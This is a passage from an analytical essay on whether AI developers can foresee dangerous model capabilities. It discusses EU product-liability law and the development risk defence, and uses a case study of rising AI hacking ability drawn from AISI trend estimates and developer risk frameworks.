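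These precautions have gaps. A margin covers only identified risks, so it gives no direct protection against an ability nobody has thought of. A developer can recall a model that runs on the developer's own computers, but not one that people have downloaded. Staged release is therefore the most useful precaution against unforeseen abilities, since it limits how many people can exploit one before the developer learns of it. Anderljung and colleagues also suggested avoiding large jumps in ability between successive models, which would make surprises smaller.

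### What a developer ought to have known

Foreseeability also matters in law because it can determine which risks a developer has to manage and who pays for harm. The AI Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use of a system outside its intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Providers of high-risk AI systems have to assess the risks of both intended use and such misuse.

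The phrase is mainly about how people behave, not what a model can do. A developer that knows its model is good at hacking can hardly call criminals' attempts to use it unforeseeable. The harder question is whether the developer should have known that the model was good at hacking.

The European Union's new law on defective products, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), comes closer to answering it. The law now explicitly covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. An injured person has to show a defect, damage and a link between them, but doesn't have to show that the company was careless. The company can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Lawyers call this the development risk defence, and it is much the same claim a developer makes when it says nobody could have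 foreseen what its model would do.

The defence is narrower than it sounds. The EU's 1985 directive on defective products contained an earlier version, which the European Court of Justice interpreted in *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997). The Commission argued that British law turned strict liability into a test of carelessness by considering what a producer of similar goods might be expected to have discovered. The court dismissed the case because the Commission had not proved that British courts would misapply the rule. But it held that the standard was the most advanced accessible knowledge, "of which the producer is presumed to have been informed", regardless of what the producer actually knew or what was normal in its industry.

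The introductory notes to the Council of the EU's text of the new directive include the same standard, so a developer cannot defend itself by saying its staff had not read a paper.

Companies once had no realistic way to find some published research. *The development risks defence*, by two members of the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes how the court's adviser illustrated this in 1997. He contrasted an American study in an international English-language journal with similar research published in Chinese, in a journal that did not circulate outside Manchuria. Search engines and automatic translation have since made the second kind of study easy to find, and the paper argues that companies can no longer realistically plead inaccessibility. It identifies a new difficulty in the volume of publications, since a company might find tens of thousands of papers on a question, many of them unreliable,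 and have no practical way to tell which are right.

AI developers face this problem in an extreme form. In February 2021, Reynolds and McDonell published a sentence for making GPT-3 work in steps, and a developer could not have called it inaccessible. A court might be less willing to treat a message-board post as scientific or technical knowledge, but a developer who read it would still have learned what to try.

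An unread forecast is a weaker basis for liability than an unread finding, because it does not show that a particular model has the ability. But the defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect, and a developer can test the finished model. If a published forecast described the danger and an ordinary test would have revealed it, the developer would probably struggle to show that discovery was impossible. This is an inference from the defence's wording, and the 1997 judgment left national courts to decide what counts as accessible knowledge.

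The new European Union directive also extends the period in which knowledge about a product counts. The 1985 version covered only what was known when the producer put the product into circulation, while the new one adds the time the product remains under the manufacturer's control. A company that runs its model on its own computers and keeps updating it stays in control, so it may have to take account of what users discover after release. EU countries can also make companies liable for undiscoverable defects in certain types of product.

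Judges will decide such cases after the harm has occurred, and are likely to find the warning signs clearer than they were beforehand, as Fischhoff's students did. The directive also leaves out much of the harm that people fear most from AI. Only individuals can claim, and only for injury, damage to property they do not use solely for work, loss or corruption of data they do not use for work at all, and the resulting losses. A company cannot claim under it when an AI-assisted attacker breaks into its systems. The Council's text also limits reasonably foreseeable use to lawful and predictable behaviour, which makes it harder to treat a model as defective because a criminal misused it.

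### The rise in hacking ability

The improvement in models' ability to attack computer systems is the best recent test of the argument, because developers, government agencies and independent researchers all wrote about it beforehand.

| Date | Statement | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Anderljung and colleagues: future models could have unprecedented ability to attack computer systems | Ability forecast |
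| By October 2025 | National Cyber Security Centre: by 2027 AI will almost certainly make attacks more effective | Dated forecast, loosely worded |
| November 2025 | AISI: the length of hacking tasks that models can complete is doubling every eight months | Measured trend |
| December 2025 | OpenAI: progress will continue, and any new model might reach the "High" risk level | Ability forecast with a stated level |
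| February 2026 | AISI, internally: the doubling time is 4.7 months | Measured trend |

The centre's forecast appears in an October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), which defines "almost certainly" as a probability of 95 to 100%. The forecast has a date and a probability, but almost any improvement would have made it true. The update also noted that models still had significant weaknesses in carrying out a whole attack without human guidance.

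OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) is more specific. The company's models had improved their scores on hacking exercises from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. OpenAI expected the trend to continue and was preparing as though each new model could reach "High", a level that includes breaking into well-defended systems through previously unknown flaws. It had therefore publicly described this kind of ability four months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

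Mythos Preview still exceeded the trends. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours takes about five doublings, which would take nearly two years at one doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview, announced about six months after Sonnet 4.5, completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. The comparison is rough, because there were only six such tasks, experts had timed few of them, and Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best model for hacking when it came out. AISI could not tell whether Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which also beat both trends, were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

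Other evidence makes the jump look smaller. On METR's broader software tasks, AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and 4 months with it, so the model was close to the existing trend. Epoch AI notes that sceptics point to GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks. If two companies reach a similar level at about the same time, a general trend is a more likely explanation than an accident in one company's training.

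Anthropic's own statements don't settle what it expected. In May 2026, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues called the model's skill at turning flaws into working attacks a "step-change" in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*. Carlini and colleagues had written that the company did not explicitly train the model to have these abilities. Both statements could be true even if the company expected a large improvement. In *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), a blogger doubted the second statement, suspecting that Anthropic had deliberately trained the model for such work. If so, Anthropic would almost certainly have foreseen the ability, but this is only a suspicion, and it contradicts what Anthropic's researchers wrote.

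The press then exaggerated the surprise. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* opened by stating that models were gaining these abilities "faster than anyone expected", and that AISI had raised its estimates twice. AISI had reported one revision, from 8 months to 4.7, and then two models that exceeded both. It had also written that its fitted curve was "not a future prediction". Models had exceeded one institute's measured trend, which is weak evidence of what everyone expected.

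In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached "Critical", the risk level above "High". It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of test results. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its stricter security rules. The company had first published its system of risk levels in December 2023, when models were far from having such cyber abilities.

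The first premise therefore fails in this case. People had named the danger years earlier, and some were preparing for it, but they misjudged how quickly it would arrive. The tests also did better than the argument suggests. Anthropic's internal tests revealed the ability before general release, and Cheng and colleagues give it as a main reason for restricting access. Anthropic (2026) has since let security teams apply for one of three levels of access. But when AISI didn't cap how much text each model could process, the models' success rates were so high that it could no longer calculate a time horizon, so a fixed list of tests can go out of date even when every danger it covers was foreseen.

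### Does an exaggerated claim still justify caution?

Some people might accept all this and still defend the exaggeration. Releasing a dangerous model may do permanent damage, whereas a developer that waits loses a few months of sales. On this view, telling governments that nobody can foresee what models will do does little harm, because it errs on the safe side.

The first part of this reply is strong. If a bad release would do 100 times as much harm as a delay, and the delay would prevent that harm, waiting is worthwhile whenever the chance of the harm is above 1%. But this calculation needs an estimate of the chance, which a forecaster can supply. It doesn't depend on the ability being unforeseeable, and a danger that people have forecast is usually a better reason to wait than one nobody can describe.

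The exaggeration also does harm. A developer that tells regulators nobody could know what its models will do is making the same argument it would use to defend itself in court after an accident. The claim discourages people from looking for forecasts and findings by implying that none can exist. It also doesn't help anyone decide how much caution is enough. If nothing about the next model is predictable, no test result could justify releasing it, and a company that intends to release it anyway has little reason to take the tests seriously. Once critics discover earlier forecasts, they may dismiss the real danger along with the exaggeration.

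The main measures that Anderljung and colleagues proposed all follow from the modest claim that testers sometimes miss things, so the case for them doesn't need a more alarming one. Some governments, however, may act only when they are alarmed, and careful wording may not alarm them.

Past forecasting errors can also help developers decide how much caution to apply, whereas a claim that capabilities are totally unpredictable cannot. In November 2025, a developer relying on AISI's estimate would have allowed 16 months for the length of hacking tasks that models can complete to double twice. By February, the same calculation gave a little over nine months, and two models then exceeded that pace too.
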